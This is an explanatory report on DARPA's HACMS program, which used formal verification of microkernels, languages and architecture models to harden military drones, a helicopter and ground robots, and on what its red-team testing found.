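# DARPA's HACMS program: formally verified military vehicles and the case for provably safe AI

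## What HACMS was and how it was organised

High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) was a research program that tested whether mathematical proof could make the software of military vehicles hard to hack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense, ran it from 2012 to 2017. In February 2017, an autonomous Boeing helicopter flew a routine mission from Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot aboard. During the flight, rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer, which handles communication and payloads. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports that the attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight, and that the pilot never touched the controls. Kathleen Fisher, who founded the program, writes in *Serving as a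 DARPA PM* (2021) that two test pilots were aboard.

DARPA has roughly 100 program managers, who can stay for up to six years. Each proposes a research program, wins the agency's approval, chooses outside groups to do the work and supervises them. Fisher, a computer scientist on loan from Tufts University, proposed HACMS. Her proposal relied on formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying software or hardware and proving that it has stated properties. As she recalls, the conventional wisdom was that these methods worked only on toy problems.

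### Hackable cars and "patch and pray"

Some of the most striking evidence of the problem came from cars. A modern car contains between 30 and 100 small computers, which control the brakes, acceleration, door locks and much else, and can all communicate over the car's internal networks. In 2010 the security researchers Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage plugged into the diagnostic port under a steering wheel and showed that they could replace the software on every computer in the car.

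A year later they did the same without touching the car, in four ways described in *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017). They put a virus on the computer that a repair shop uses for diagnostics. They exploited a programming error in the Bluetooth interface for hands-free calls. They telephoned the unit that connects the car to its roadside-assistance service, and needed 128 calls on average to break its authentication. They also made a digital song that played perfectly on a PC but took over the car's CD player by feeding it more data than its software had set aside room for. Attackers had exploited this kind of error, called a buffer overflow, on desktop computers for decades.

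The usual remedy is to wait until someone finds such an error and then send out a correction. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, in which the program's aircraft researchers describe their own work, calls this cycle "patch and pray". It works even less well for vehicles than for office computers. Fisher explained in Brookings' *Pentagon Looks to Fix “Pervasive Vulnerability” in Drones* that updating a drone's control software means practically recertifying the entire aircraft. Patches can also force recalls, as in 2015, when 1.4 million vehicles were recalled after two researchers took remote control of a Jeep on a highway. Antivirus tools have their own limits. According to the slides Fisher showed prospective bidders, DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012), they concentrate on known weaknesses, and a third of all vulnerabilities were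 in security software itself.

HACMS aimed to prevent implementation errors in software, a narrower goal than security as a whole. Weak passwords, malicious users, side-channel leaks and flawed hardware can all defeat a system whose code contains no mistakes, but Fisher and colleagues set those problems aside.

### What a proof about software establishes

Formal verification begins with a specification, a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. The aircraft researchers required, for example, that the vehicle execute only well-formed commands from the ground station. Engineers write the specification in a logical language, describe the program mathematically, and prove that the program satisfies the specification. A computer then checks the steps of the proof. The proof covers all of the program's possible inputs, whereas testing tries only some of them.

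The most demanding version is functional correctness, in which the specification describes everything the program is supposed to do and the proof shows that the code does nothing else. The theorem is B(code) ⊆ B(spec), where B(code) is the set of behaviours the code can produce and B(spec) is the set the specification allows. A buffer overflow that lets an attacker run their own instructions is outside B(spec), so a functionally correct program cannot contain one.

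No tool can automatically check every program for flaws. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will run forever. People can still verify particular programs, and the work required depends on how strong a guarantee they want. Type systems, which stop programmers from mixing incompatible kinds of data, run automatically on programs of any size but guarantee little. Interactive proof assistants, in which an expert guides the computer through a proof, can establish full functional correctness, but they require PhD-level expertise and in 2017 could handle programs of at most around 100,000 lines.

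All of these results are conditional, and DARPA wrote the condition into the program's goal from the start. DARPA wanted a tool that would generate code together with a proof that the code meets its functional specification (F), safety and security policies (P) and resource limits (R). The proof would hold when the code runs on hardware that fits the hardware description (H), in an environment that fits the environmental description (E). In symbols, the theorem is (H ∧ E) ⇒ (F ∧ P ∧ R). If the real processor departs from H, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to that machine.

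This has happened in practice. In 2011 the programming-language researcher John Regehr reported on a tool that tests compilers (the programs that translate source code into machine instructions) with random programs. It found 325 bugs in C compilers, including a few in CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The CompCert bugs were in a front end that the proof did not cover and in the hardware model that the proof relied on. In about six CPU-years of testing, Regehr's team found none of the errors in CompCert's verified middle section that they had found in every other compiler.

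A specification can also leave out something that matters, so that the proof succeeds but the system is still unsafe. Klein and colleagues see a practical benefit in writing down the assumptions, because engineers then know where to direct their testing. HACMS also paid for a red team, professional penetration testers who attack a system and report its weaknesses, partly to catch assumptions the researchers had missed.

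### Why DARPA tried again

Fisher and colleagues concede that proponents of formal methods had for decades promised software without exploitable bugs and had not delivered it. They hypothesised that the techniques had now become good enough for real systems, and gave four reasons.

One was faster computers. Proof tools often have to search enormous numbers of possibilities, so three decades of exponential growth in transistor counts and clock speeds greatly increased what they could handle.

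Another was automation, much of which grew out of the Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. To use it on software, an engineer represents each relevant bit of memory as a variable and writes a formula describing how the program could misbehave, for instance by writing past the end of an array. If a solver proves that no assignment satisfies the formula, the misbehaviour cannot occur in the part of the program the formula covers. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, and no known algorithm is fast on every formula, but good heuristics solve many practical cases quickly. Later tools called SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers extended the method from single bits to integers, vectors and arrays.

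To show how fast these tools had improved, the paper cites an experiment by Daniel Le Berre and colleagues. They ran the winning SAT solvers from the annual competitions of 2002 to 2011 on the same 2011-era machine, using the problems from the 2009 contest. The best solver from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best from 2011 took 40 seconds. Because the hardware was identical, the gain came from better algorithms alone. The gain was 25-fold, not the "two orders of magnitude" claimed in the paper. The experiment also used competition problems, so it is only indirect evidence about the effort of verifying a helicopter.

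Earlier researchers had to invent their own proof tools, which left little capacity for proving anything interesting. By the 2010s there were many robust, documented and publicly available tools that people other than their inventors could use productively.

The last reason, which the three call more subjective, was that critical systems had become too complex for testing and intuition. Engineers at Amazon Web Services had turned to model checking, an automatic search through the possible states of a design, because "once in a million" events happen every second in a system that large. This is a reason to think industry needed formal methods, but it isn't evidence about whether they would work on a vehicle.

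Fisher and colleagues describe two existing pieces of software as crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the program. They were the compiler CompCert and seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that must run with full hardware privileges) from the Australian laboratory NICTA, with a proof of functional correctness. Both were efficient enough for practical use, which answered the criticism that formal verification worked only on toy problems. They were also useful things to verify, because every program on a computer depends on the operating system beneath it and on the compiler that translated it.

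Neither one was a vehicle, which combines many components, and proofs about separate components do not automatically add up to a proof about the whole. Interviewed by Seffers and Ackerman for *Software Increases Unmanned Craft Survivability*, Fisher named this as one of the program's main challenges and called such composition "the only way to build large systems". She also said that HACMS had given up on verifying legacy code, and that researchers would instead write new code and prove things about it as they went.

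### Dates, money and managers

Fisher briefed prospective bidders in Arlington, Virginia, on 21 February 2012. DARPA issued the formal solicitation, *High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012), two days later, and work began that August. The final demonstration took place in Sterling, Virginia, in April 2017, according to *SMACCM*, the project page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4.

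Published figures for the program's cost differ. The Brookings article, from the program's first months, gave $60 million over four years. Fisher, writing in 2021, gave $80 million over four and a half years. Her figure is probably more reliable because she wrote after the money had been spent. DARPA's budget request to Congress, *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2013), lists $8.25 million for fiscal year 2012, $16.1 million for 2013 and $23.1 million for 2014.

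Fisher was at DARPA from 2011 to 2014 and managed the first half of the program. John Launchbury and Raymond Richards managed it after her. Launchbury also founded Galois, one of the program's contractors, according to the company's *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA “Game Changer” Award*. The three managers' 2017 paper is the best overview of HACMS in print, but all three had a stake in the program's success.

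HACMS overlapped with an older and, at first, larger DARPA program called CRASH (Clean-slate design of Resilient, Adaptive, Secure Hosts). CRASH took biological immune systems as its model and aimed to redesign processors and operating systems to resist attacks, adapt to new ones and repair themselves. It also planned to produce formally verified operating-system modules, and DARPA budgeted for both programs under the same heading. The two programs look like parallel efforts on a shared problem, with neither growing out of the other. The budget document labels a program on hidden backdoors in commercial equipment as formerly part of HACMS, but it has no similar note linking HACMS to CRASH.

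### Phases, vehicles and the assumed attacker

The plan divided the work into three phases of 18 months. The red team, led by Draper Laboratory, first attacked the unmodified vehicles to establish a baseline and broke into all of them. At the end of each phase, the researchers handed over working vehicles with new software, and the red team assessed whether each vehicle still did its job and how hard it was to break into. DARPA defined a successful attack broadly, to include injecting arbitrary code, forcing sensors to deliver false values or preventing users from achieving their mission. The research teams did not compete with one another, and DARPA did not plan to eliminate any of them along the way.

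HACMS paired each open research vehicle, whose code every researcher in the program could study and change, with a "transition" vehicle that was proprietary or otherwise restricted. Only people with ties to the transition vehicle's owner could work on it. Researchers developed their methods on the open vehicle, and the owner's engineers then applied them to the transition vehicle, so the specialists in formal methods did not need security clearances. The air team's pair was a hobbyist quadcopter, later called the SMACCMcopter, and the Unmanned Little Bird, Boeing's full-size helicopter, which can fly with or without pilots. A separate ground team had its own pair.

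Vehicles also suited the approach because the control theory behind brakes and steering comes down to concise equations, which keeps the specification short. For a program like PowerPoint, Fisher said in 2012, by the time you finish writing the specification "you might as well have written the implementation."

A claim of security also needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can reach and can do. The HACMS attacker had complete knowledge of the vehicle, including its design process, architecture and all of its source code, so a vehicle could not pass just because its workings were secret. However, the attacker had no physical access to the vehicle. Fisher and colleagues justify the focus on remote attacks on the grounds that one attacker could strike many vehicles at once across a wide area, while physical attacks on that scale would take far more resources. They also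 assumed that the hardware was correct, to limit the program's scope.

The air team also assumed that an authorised user may issue any command, including one that crashes the aircraft, because the designers did not want to limit in advance what a legitimate operator could do with a military drone. An attacker who steals an operator's identity can therefore issue any command too, and Cofer and colleagues say that no straightforward defence exists. Software also cannot stop an enemy from jamming the radio. The team could only require the aircraft to reject unauthorised commands, carry out authorised ones promptly when the link works, and follow a set procedure when it fails. The later tests, including the attacks on the Mesa flight, were harsher than the original threat model in one respect, because they let the attacker start inside the vehicle, in a component that the designers did not trust.

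### The air team

The air team's project, SMACCM (Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models), received $18 million from the program. Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, was the prime contractor. It worked with the University of Minnesota to model the architecture of the whole aircraft and prove that the parts fit together. Galois developed languages for writing flight-control code free of common errors. NICTA, which later became Data61, supplied the operating systems, including seL4. Boeing contributed the helicopter and its practical problems. Boeing's engineers, who were not specialists in formal methods, did most of the rebuilding of the helicopter's software.

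Fisher aimed to have the quadcopter running only verified or automatically generated software by the end of the program. For the helicopter, she promised this for only some of the security-critical code.

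## How the vehicle software was built and what was proved

Suppose an attacker sends the SMACCMcopter, a quadcopter, a forged radio command to land. A radio driver on the mission computer receives the raw bytes and passes them to a crypto component, which holds the secret keys and checks whether the message came from the ground station. The crypto component forwards genuine commands to a driver for the CAN bus, the internal network that links the mission computer to the flight computer, and the flight computer carries them out. The forged command fails the check, so the flight computer never receives it.

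Besides the check itself, this outcome requires a crypto component free of errors like buffer overflows, which could let the attacker use the message to take it over. There must also be no other route to the CAN bus, and the software on the aircraft must match the design that the engineers analysed. The air team used a safe programming language for the first problem, the seL4 microkernel for the second, and a set of architecture models, from which it built the final system, for the third. Klein and colleagues also assume that the cryptography is correct and that the attacker can't guess the key.

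An attacker might instead start inside the mission computer. Part of it is a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer that runs Linux and the camera and WiFi software. The designers expected attackers to break into the VM. It can send messages to the crypto component, because its image data goes to the ground station that way, but it has no connection to the CAN bus driver and no access to the memory that holds the keys.

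None of this stops an attacker who controls the ground station. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) addresses that gap by adding runtime monitoring to seL4's isolation.

### seL4 and the proof of isolation

A program running on seL4 can use a kernel object only if it holds a capability, which combines a reference to the object with a set of rights over it. For example, a program with the right to send to an "endpoint", a kind of mailbox, can send messages to whichever program has the right to receive from it. The sender gains no access to the receiver's memory.

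The proof of functional correctness covers the kernel's 10,000 lines of C. This isn't enough for security, because a specification could itself allow one program to interfere with another. The seL4 researchers therefore proved three more properties:

- Authority confinement means that no component can ever gain more rights than the system's access-control policy gives it. An engineer can check the policy once, without considering every way the system might run.
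- Integrity means that a component can't modify data unless the policy allows it. If A's only right over B is to send it messages, A can change only itself, B's message buffer and the state of B's thread.
- Confidentiality means that a component can't learn about another one without permission. This proof requires a more restrictive setup than integrity does. It covers information hidden in the kernel's own storage, but not timing channels, in which a program infers secrets from how long operations take.

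Because of that last exception, the isolation theorem does not rule out Linux learning something about the cryptographic keys by measuring time.

These theorems also help only if the system hands out capabilities correctly. A system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one mistake could open a path around the crypto component. To address this, the seL4 group used CAmkES, a platform on which engineers describe a system as components and the connections between them. CAmkES generates the code that carries messages between components, a detailed list of which component holds which capability, and a proof that this list permits the same connections as the engineers' description. When the computer starts, a small program called the initialiser hands out the capabilities on the list.

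The quadcopter's flight computer was a small microcontroller that ran a different operating system, eChronos, which Data61 designed for chips without memory protection. Trustworthy Systems reports a result from February 2014, in which the group proved some properties of the eChronos code by model checking. This is narrower than the claim by Cofer and colleagues that eChronos is formally verified. Without memory protection, the operating system can't stop a faulty task from overwriting another task's data, so the safety of the flight code depended heavily on the language it was written in.

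### Ivory and Tower

That language was Ivory, which Galois built for the project in about six engineer-months. Programmers write Ivory inside Haskell, an existing language with a powerful type system, and the Ivory compiler turns their programs into C. *Guilt Free Ivory*, by Elliott, Pike and colleagues, describes Ivory as enforcing memory safety and avoiding most "undefined behaviours", which are operations whose results the C standard leaves open.

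Ivory does this by leaving out the features of C that make such errors easy. Arrays have a fixed length, programmers can't do arithmetic on pointers (stored memory addresses), and a pointer can never be empty. Programs can't request and release memory as they run, so they can't use memory after releasing it. Programmers can convert a number only to a type that can hold every value of the original type, unless they supply a default for values that don't fit. The compiler rejects any program that breaks these rules.

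This guarantee is much weaker than functional correctness. An autopilot that turns left when it should turn right can be memory safe, and so can a crypto component that doesn't check who sent a message. In the case of the forged landing command, Ivory prevents the attacker from taking over the crypto component through a memory error, but Klein and colleagues assume that the component handles the command correctly.

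Ivory's guarantee was weaker, but the language scaled to far more code. Galois rewrote the quadcopter's autopilot in Ivory and called it SMACCMPilot. After 16 months, the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of what Fisher and colleagues call high-assurance code, but it still lacked some of the original autopilot's functions, including about a fifth of its GPS waypoint navigation. Galois also created Tower, an extension of Ivory for describing tasks that run at the same time and the connections between them. Its compiler generates the C code that connects the tasks, as well as a model of the architecture for other tools to analyse.

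### Proving that the parts fit together

The architecture models are written in AADL (Architecture Analysis and Design Language), an industry standard for describing processors, networks, software tasks and the connections between them. In place of each component's code, the models include a contract that states what the component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. A tool called AGREE then tries to prove that the components' contracts together imply the contract for the whole system.

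Rockwell Collins' engineers give a small example in slides by Cofer, Backes and colleagues (2016), *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models*. A version with two components works as follows. Component A receives a number x and produces y. It assumes x < 20 and guarantees y < 2x. Component B receives y and produces z. It assumes y < 20 and guarantees z < y + 15. The engineer wants to show that if x < 10, then z < 50. AGREE has to prove three things:

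1. A's assumption holds, because x < 10 implies x < 20.
2. B's assumption holds, because y < 2x and x < 10 imply y < 20.
3. The system's guarantee holds, because z < y + 15 and y < 20 imply z < 35, which is below 50.

If the engineer allowed any x below 15, AGREE would fail to prove B's assumption and would produce a counterexample, such as x = 12 and y = 23. Real contracts also describe how values change over time, so AGREE uses a model checker to search for violations.

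AGREE doesn't examine the inside of components, which keeps each proof small. In one test on a medical infusion pump controller, analyzing a single large model took more than an hour and proved 12 of 19 properties. Dividing the model into components cut the analysis time to four and a half minutes. On the helicopter, the team used AGREE to check the rules for which ground station may control which functions. Engineers must still show that each component's code satisfies its contract. Cofer and colleagues allow them to do this by model checking or testing, so an AGREE proof can rest partly on tests.

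A second tool, Resolute, handles claims that are harder to express as formulas. It builds an assurance case, a structured argument in which evidence or smaller claims support each claim. One of the team's claims was "The UAV executes only unmodified commands from the ground station." Resolute splits this into two smaller claims, that the encryption algorithm is correct and that every command passes through the decryption component before anything executes it. It checks the second by tracing messages from component to component through the connections in the AADL model. If an engineer later adds a connection that bypasses decryption, this part of the argument fails automatically. Resolute can't check the first claim this way, so the engineers have to supply other evidence that the algorithm is correct.

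Finally, a tool called Trusted Build used the AADL description to generate the operating-system settings, the task schedules and the code for communication between tasks. It combined these with the components and the operating system to produce software that the engineers loaded directly onto the aircraft. Generating the code from the design removed a common source of error, in which programmers build something slightly different from what the analysts checked.

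### Retrofitting the helicopter

The researchers could replace all of the quadcopter's software, but Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird already had a working mission computer, which ran 87,000 lines of C++ as one large application on Linux. The team rebuilt this software in stages. Launchbury named the process a "seismic security retrofit", after the way engineers strengthen old buildings against earthquakes. Klein and colleagues give a slightly simplified account of it in four steps.

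In step one, the engineers moved the whole system, unchanged, into a single virtual machine (VM) on top of seL4. This added no security, because an attacker who broke into the camera software would still be in the same VM as everything else, but running on seL4 made the later steps possible.

In step two, they split the system into separate VMs, one for communication with the ground station and one for the camera and its navigation software, and wrote a small component to share the network connection. seL4 now kept the parts separate, except for a few narrow channels between them. Dividing the system further would have isolated the parts better but taken more work and slowed communication. The ground-station VM still contained a full copy of Linux, and the diagrams in Klein and colleagues' preprint show it on the trusted side of the system.

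In step three, the engineers removed that copy of Linux. They used Ivory to rewrite the ground-station link, the cryptography and the mission manager as native components, which run directly on seL4. They left the camera and WiFi software in a Linux VM because rewriting it would have taken more effort than it was worth.

The fourth step was to analyze the whole system by considering what an attacker could do from each component. The network component was ordinary C code. An attacker who took it over could alter or insert packets, but those packets would fail authentication. An attacker who took over the camera VM could send false data to the mission manager, so the mission manager had to validate that data. Ivory doesn't guarantee that the validation is correct, so this part of the argument depends on careful programming.

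Work on the helicopter's flight computer came last. Boeing rewrote some of the computer's control and input/output code in Ivory. Fisher and colleagues report that new modules for geofencing and for detecting whether the aircraft is on the ground were proved functionally correct.

The Boeing engineers who did most of this work came from the company's defence business as well as its research arm. This is good evidence that people without a background in formal methods can use the tools, but weaker evidence that a company could use them alone, since the tools' inventors were on the team and gave some support.

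### What the proofs left out

Klein and colleagues proved theorems about the kernel, its configuration and some of the communication code, but no single theorem covers the path from the ground station to the motors. They say the connection between these theorems and the overall security analysis "remains informal", but they think an end-to-end theorem is feasible.

Fisher and colleagues make the stronger claim that, in the first phase, the air team proved that the whole quadcopter is memory safe, drops every unauthenticated or malformed message, and eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it. The two accounts are compatible if the proofs about messages are about the architecture model. Those proofs would then apply to the real aircraft only if every component satisfied its contract and the build tool translated the model faithfully.

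Several specific parts also lacked proofs:

- The team did not verify most of Trusted Build, only the code it used for communication between seL4 components. A bug elsewhere in the tool could produce software that differs from the model. A later DARPA program worked on this problem, and Collins Aerospace's *Briefcase Full of Proofs* (2020) lists code generation "with proof of equivalence" among its tools.
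- CAmkES produced proofs for only one of its three kinds of connection. The proof about the initialiser covered a precise model of that program, not its actual code.
- The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a formal proof, because the hardware required it. The team accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.
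- Nobody proved anything about Linux or the camera software. The design assumed that attackers would take them over.

The seL4 proofs also didn't cover every version of the kernel. In 2018, Klein and colleagues listed the full set of proofs as current for one ARM configuration, and only the functional correctness proof for a second, which supports virtual machines. They listed no current proof for x86, the processor type in the helicopter's original mission computer. The retrofit began by running the existing Linux system unchanged on top of seL4, so the helicopter probably flew with a version of the kernel that the proofs didn't cover, though that version would have shared much of its design with the verified one.

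### What the proofs cost

The main reason for leaving so much unverified was the labor that verification requires. The seL4 team spent about two person-years designing and writing the kernel and 11 more proving it correct. The proof is about 480,000 lines long, or 48 lines for every line of C. The team spent another nine person-years improving its proof tools.

At a rate of 13 person-years per 10,000 lines, verifying the 87,000 lines on the helicopter's mission computer would take about 113 person-years. This rough estimate assumes that effort grows in proportion to code size. A larger program might take more effort per line because its parts interact in more ways, or less because much of the code is routine. The estimate also leaves out Linux, the flight computer and the work on tools. Even so, 113 person-years at about $159,000 each would have used the air team's entire $18 million budget.

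seL4 was unusually expensive, however. CompCert, the verified C compiler, took its creator Xavier Leroy three person-years, with 42,000 lines of code and proof combined. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference, which they label as speculation. It is easy to specify a correct compiler, because the program it produces must behave like the program it was given, whereas a kernel has no such short definition. A compiler also works in a series of separate passes, so the proof divides into smaller ones, while the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another.

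| System | What it is | Size | Effort in person-years | HACMS funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Microkernel | 10,000 lines of code, 480,000 of proof | 13, plus 9 on tools | Not for the original proof; HACMS paid for later work |
| CompCert | C compiler | 42,000 lines of code and proof | 3 | No, it came before HACMS |
| CertiKOS (mC2 version) | Multicore kernel | 6,500 lines of code | About 4 | Yes, in part |
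| RockSalt | Checker for sandboxed browser code | 100 lines of code, 10,000 of proof | Under 2 | Unlikely, given its date |

Yale University's CertiKOS kernel is the closest comparison with seL4. *CertiKOS* (Shao, 2018) credits funding from HACMS and its sister program CRASH, and shows the kernel running on LandShark, a HACMS ground robot. *Building Certified Concurrent OS Kernels* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2019) describes a version called mC2 that runs on several processor cores at once. On an unmanned ground vehicle, mC2 hosted three copies of Linux in separate virtual machines, so that an attacker who took over one could not break into the others.

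The Yale team divided the kernel into layers, gave each layer its own specification, and proved each layer correct using only the specification of the layer below. The final theorem is that any program running on the real kernel behaves as it would on the kernel's specification, and that every system call (a program's request to the kernel) eventually returns. The proof relies on a hand-written model of the x86 hardware and doesn't cover some device drivers or the code that starts the machine.

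The proof exposed a bug that all of the team's tests had missed. When several cores need the same data, mC2 gives each one a numbered ticket, and each core waits while the number being served is lower than its own. After about four billion tickets, the counter overflows and returns to zero. Because the number being served is never lower than zero, a core holding ticket zero would go ahead even if another core was still using the data.

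The multicore work took about two person-years, on top of two for the single-core kernel it extended. Shao's slides give a total of under three. If the total was about four, CertiKOS took about half as much effort per line as seL4, and verifying the helicopter's mission computer at that rate would still take more than 50 person-years.

Harvard's RockSalt project verified a tool that checks whether untrusted code can escape a web browser's sandbox. The tool ran faster than Google's own checker. RockSalt did not come out of HACMS; its developers published it in 2012, the year the program began.

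HACMS kept costs down mainly by reusing proofs. The seL4 team had already verified the kernel's core, and both aircraft could use the kernel to contain unverified software. Klein and colleagues argue that engineers can now build high-assurance systems on seL4 for less than the cost of traditional testing. They limit this claim to systems whose security depends mostly on keeping components apart, and expect the benefits to shrink when security depends on the behaviour of many large components.

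## What the red teams found and who used the technology afterwards

Draper Laboratory's red team included the company Assured Information Security, which did most of the penetration testing, and Oxford University, which improved a tool for checking models of the software. The testers sat in on the researchers' design meetings. Cofer and colleagues call them "friendly adversaries" because they told the researchers about each weakness in time to fix it before the next round of testing.

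Most published accounts of the results come from people who built the vehicles or managed the program. The red team's own account, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), summarises the findings and leaves the details to separate assessments of the vehicles. It praises the results highly but also lists problems that the other accounts leave out.

### The tests, phase by phase

The testers first attacked the unmodified vehicles and took over all four: the quadcopter, the helicopter, a ground robot and a car. Fisher and colleagues say the testers had six weeks of unrestricted access, while Seffers and Ackerman say they had one month per vehicle.

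The quadcopter was easy to hijack, partly because its radio link was unencrypted. The testers connected to it in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. Fisher and colleagues suspect that the manufacturer cared more about ensuring that someone could always control the aircraft than about keeping strangers out. The testers compromised Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird within an hour through configuration and memory errors in third-party components.

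At the end of Phase 1, the testers had six weeks to disrupt the rebuilt quadcopter by radio, again with access to all the source code. They did not break in, and a penetration-testing expert at DARPA said it was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

The red team did find a flaw in an early version of the quadcopter's communication software, although Draper doesn't date the discovery. The flaw allowed a replay attack, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again. A replayed message can pass an authenticity check because the ground station created it, so proving that the aircraft rejects unauthenticated messages doesn't rule out this attack. A tester found the flaw by hand, and the team then showed that its own analysis tools could find it too.

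By Phase 2, the quadcopter had a second computer running seL4, the verified microkernel, with the camera software in a Linux partition. The testers received root access to that partition, which let them run any code there with full administrator rights. A real attacker would first have had to break into Linux, so starting with root access tested seL4's isolation directly.

Fisher and colleagues report that after six weeks the testers had not escaped from the partition, disrupted the vehicles' operation or broken in remotely. In one test they attacked from on board the quadcopter while it was flying and destroyed the camera application, but everything needed for flight kept working. The helicopter also flew with the new software 18 months earlier than planned, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

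### The final flights

The Phase 3 flights demonstrated prepared attacks, so they are weaker evidence than six weeks of open-ended testing, but they do show what isolation achieved. *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (McKenna, 2017) describes an attack that began at a USB port where the helicopter stored its flight data.

The helicopter's camera can lock onto a point on the ground and calculate its coordinates, and the aircraft then circles that point. On the original software, a virus from the USB device infected the data-logging program, spread to the camera software and stowed the camera. The helicopter lost its guidance and had to abandon the mission. On the rebuilt version, the logging program and the camera software each ran in a separate partition with its own copy of Linux. The virus still infected the logging program but could not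 spread further.

A second attack started in the camera software, as if someone in the supply chain had tampered with it before delivery. The attack was meant to change the helicopter's waypoints and send the aircraft into simulated restricted airspace. The rebuilt software blocked this attack too.

The team also flew the quadcopter with and without the new software. On the unprotected version, attackers entered through the camera's WiFi connection, replaced the encryption keys and took control of the aircraft from their own ground station. On the rebuilt version they could still interfere with the camera, but they couldn't reach the keys or the flight controls.

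Both aircraft also had a geofencing monitor, which overrides the rest of the software if an attack or an ordinary bug would take the aircraft outside its permitted area. According to Fisher and colleagues, neither the infected USB device nor the compromised camera could make the helicopter leave that area.

### What the red team could still break

Draper Laboratory concludes that the final vehicles were "resilient against most forms of attack to a degree rarely seen", even among hardened systems already in use. Its team found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the formally verified components it assessed in the last phase. Cofer and colleagues quote this passage in their paper but leave out the next one, about the problems that remained.

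The most serious problems were in communications security. For nearly every critical communications weakness in the original vehicles, the red team found a corresponding critical vulnerability in the final ones. Draper doesn't count this as a failure of the HACMS tools, because DARPA had decided early on that many aspects of communications security were out of scope, and none of the tools claimed to provide proven cryptographic protection. But the weaknesses still mattered to anyone who wanted to use the vehicles, and the security argument largely assumed that this part of the system was secure.

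Other problems came from specifications that did not capture what people wanted. The red team got an aircraft to violate its geofence and found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles. The geofence violation is compatible with the correctness proof for the helicopter's geofencing module, because the specification may have permitted it. Draper doesn't say which aircraft was involved, so the flaw may not have been in the helicopter's module.

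The red team also found that non-experts didn't always understand what each tool had been verified to do, so they could overestimate the guarantees they had and build an insecure system. This makes Boeing's success with the helicopter weaker evidence that ordinary engineers could apply the tools on their own.

These findings are hard to reconcile with some of the researchers' statements. Cofer and colleagues write that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft. Fisher goes further in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, saying that the red team was unable to disrupt the rebuilt vehicles in any test after the baseline. Draper's summary doesn't link most of the remaining flaws to particular vehicles, so some of them may have been confined to the ground vehicles or to parts the researchers had not rebuilt. But the geofencing violation was on an aircraft,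 and Draper says the communications flaws were in newly implemented software. The red team's account deserves more weight because its job was to find flaws and it had no system of its own to defend.

### How strong the evidence is

The tests were demanding. The same team that had quickly broken into the original vehicles failed against the rebuilt ones, despite having full knowledge of the code. The attackers also started with more access as the program went on, including administrator rights on one of the onboard computers. Few commercial products are tested by attackers who start with that much access.

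A hostile government, however, could spend far longer than six weeks looking for flaws in a military aircraft. Failing to find any in six weeks doesn't show that there are none, which is why the proofs matter.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The researchers added authentication and partitioned the software, and both would have helped without verification. No published account describes a comparison vehicle rebuilt with the same design but unverified code. The best evidence that the proofs made a difference is the pattern of flaws. The verified components had none of the memory errors or isolation failures they were designed to rule out, while flaws did appear in communications and in the specifications.

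The red team tried some formal verification as an independent check. Its test program, far smaller than an autopilot, made two lights blink and was written in Ivory and Tower, the air team's languages for safe code. The team extracted a model from the generated C code and proved that the program could switch the lights only in the intended pattern. It also confirmed that Tower's rules prevent deadlocks and similar timing errors, but only for settings taken from a few example programs.

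### The ground vehicles

Much less is public about the ground vehicles. The original two were the LandShark, a robot used mostly for border patrol and mine clearing, and an American-built car. The air team had a prime contractor, but DARPA assembled the ground team from separate bidders, including HRL (the former Hughes Research Laboratories) with General Motors, the research institute SRI and several universities.

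Later in the program, HRL led a Ground Transition Team that included TARDEC, the US Army's research centre for tanks and other vehicles. According to Trustworthy Systems, the team worked on a small Army robot called the GVR-Bot and on a Heavy Equipment Transporter, a very large truck fitted with the Army's self-driving kit. On both vehicles, seL4-based software replaced or ran alongside the existing systems. The team also developed tools to help non-experts combine verified and unverified software on one vehicle while protecting the verified software from the unverified software.

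The most detailed public account of the ground work is Carnegie Mellon University's *High-Assurance SPIRAL* (2017), which deals with collisions as well as hacking. The researchers used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a robot with a certain kind of controller will not drive into an obstacle, provided that a mathematical model of its motion is accurate. The tool then derived a condition for the robot to check as it drives: the nearest obstacle must be farther away than the robot's stopping distance. A second tool, SPIRAL, turned this condition into code. If the check fails, the robot goes into a failsafe mode.

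The team also had to protect the check from false sensor data. The software compared the robot's GPS position with the position calculated from its wheel rotation. If the two positions differed by more than the sensors' normal error, someone was probably faking the GPS signal. In a live demonstration with this software, the LandShark stopped safely in front of an obstacle.

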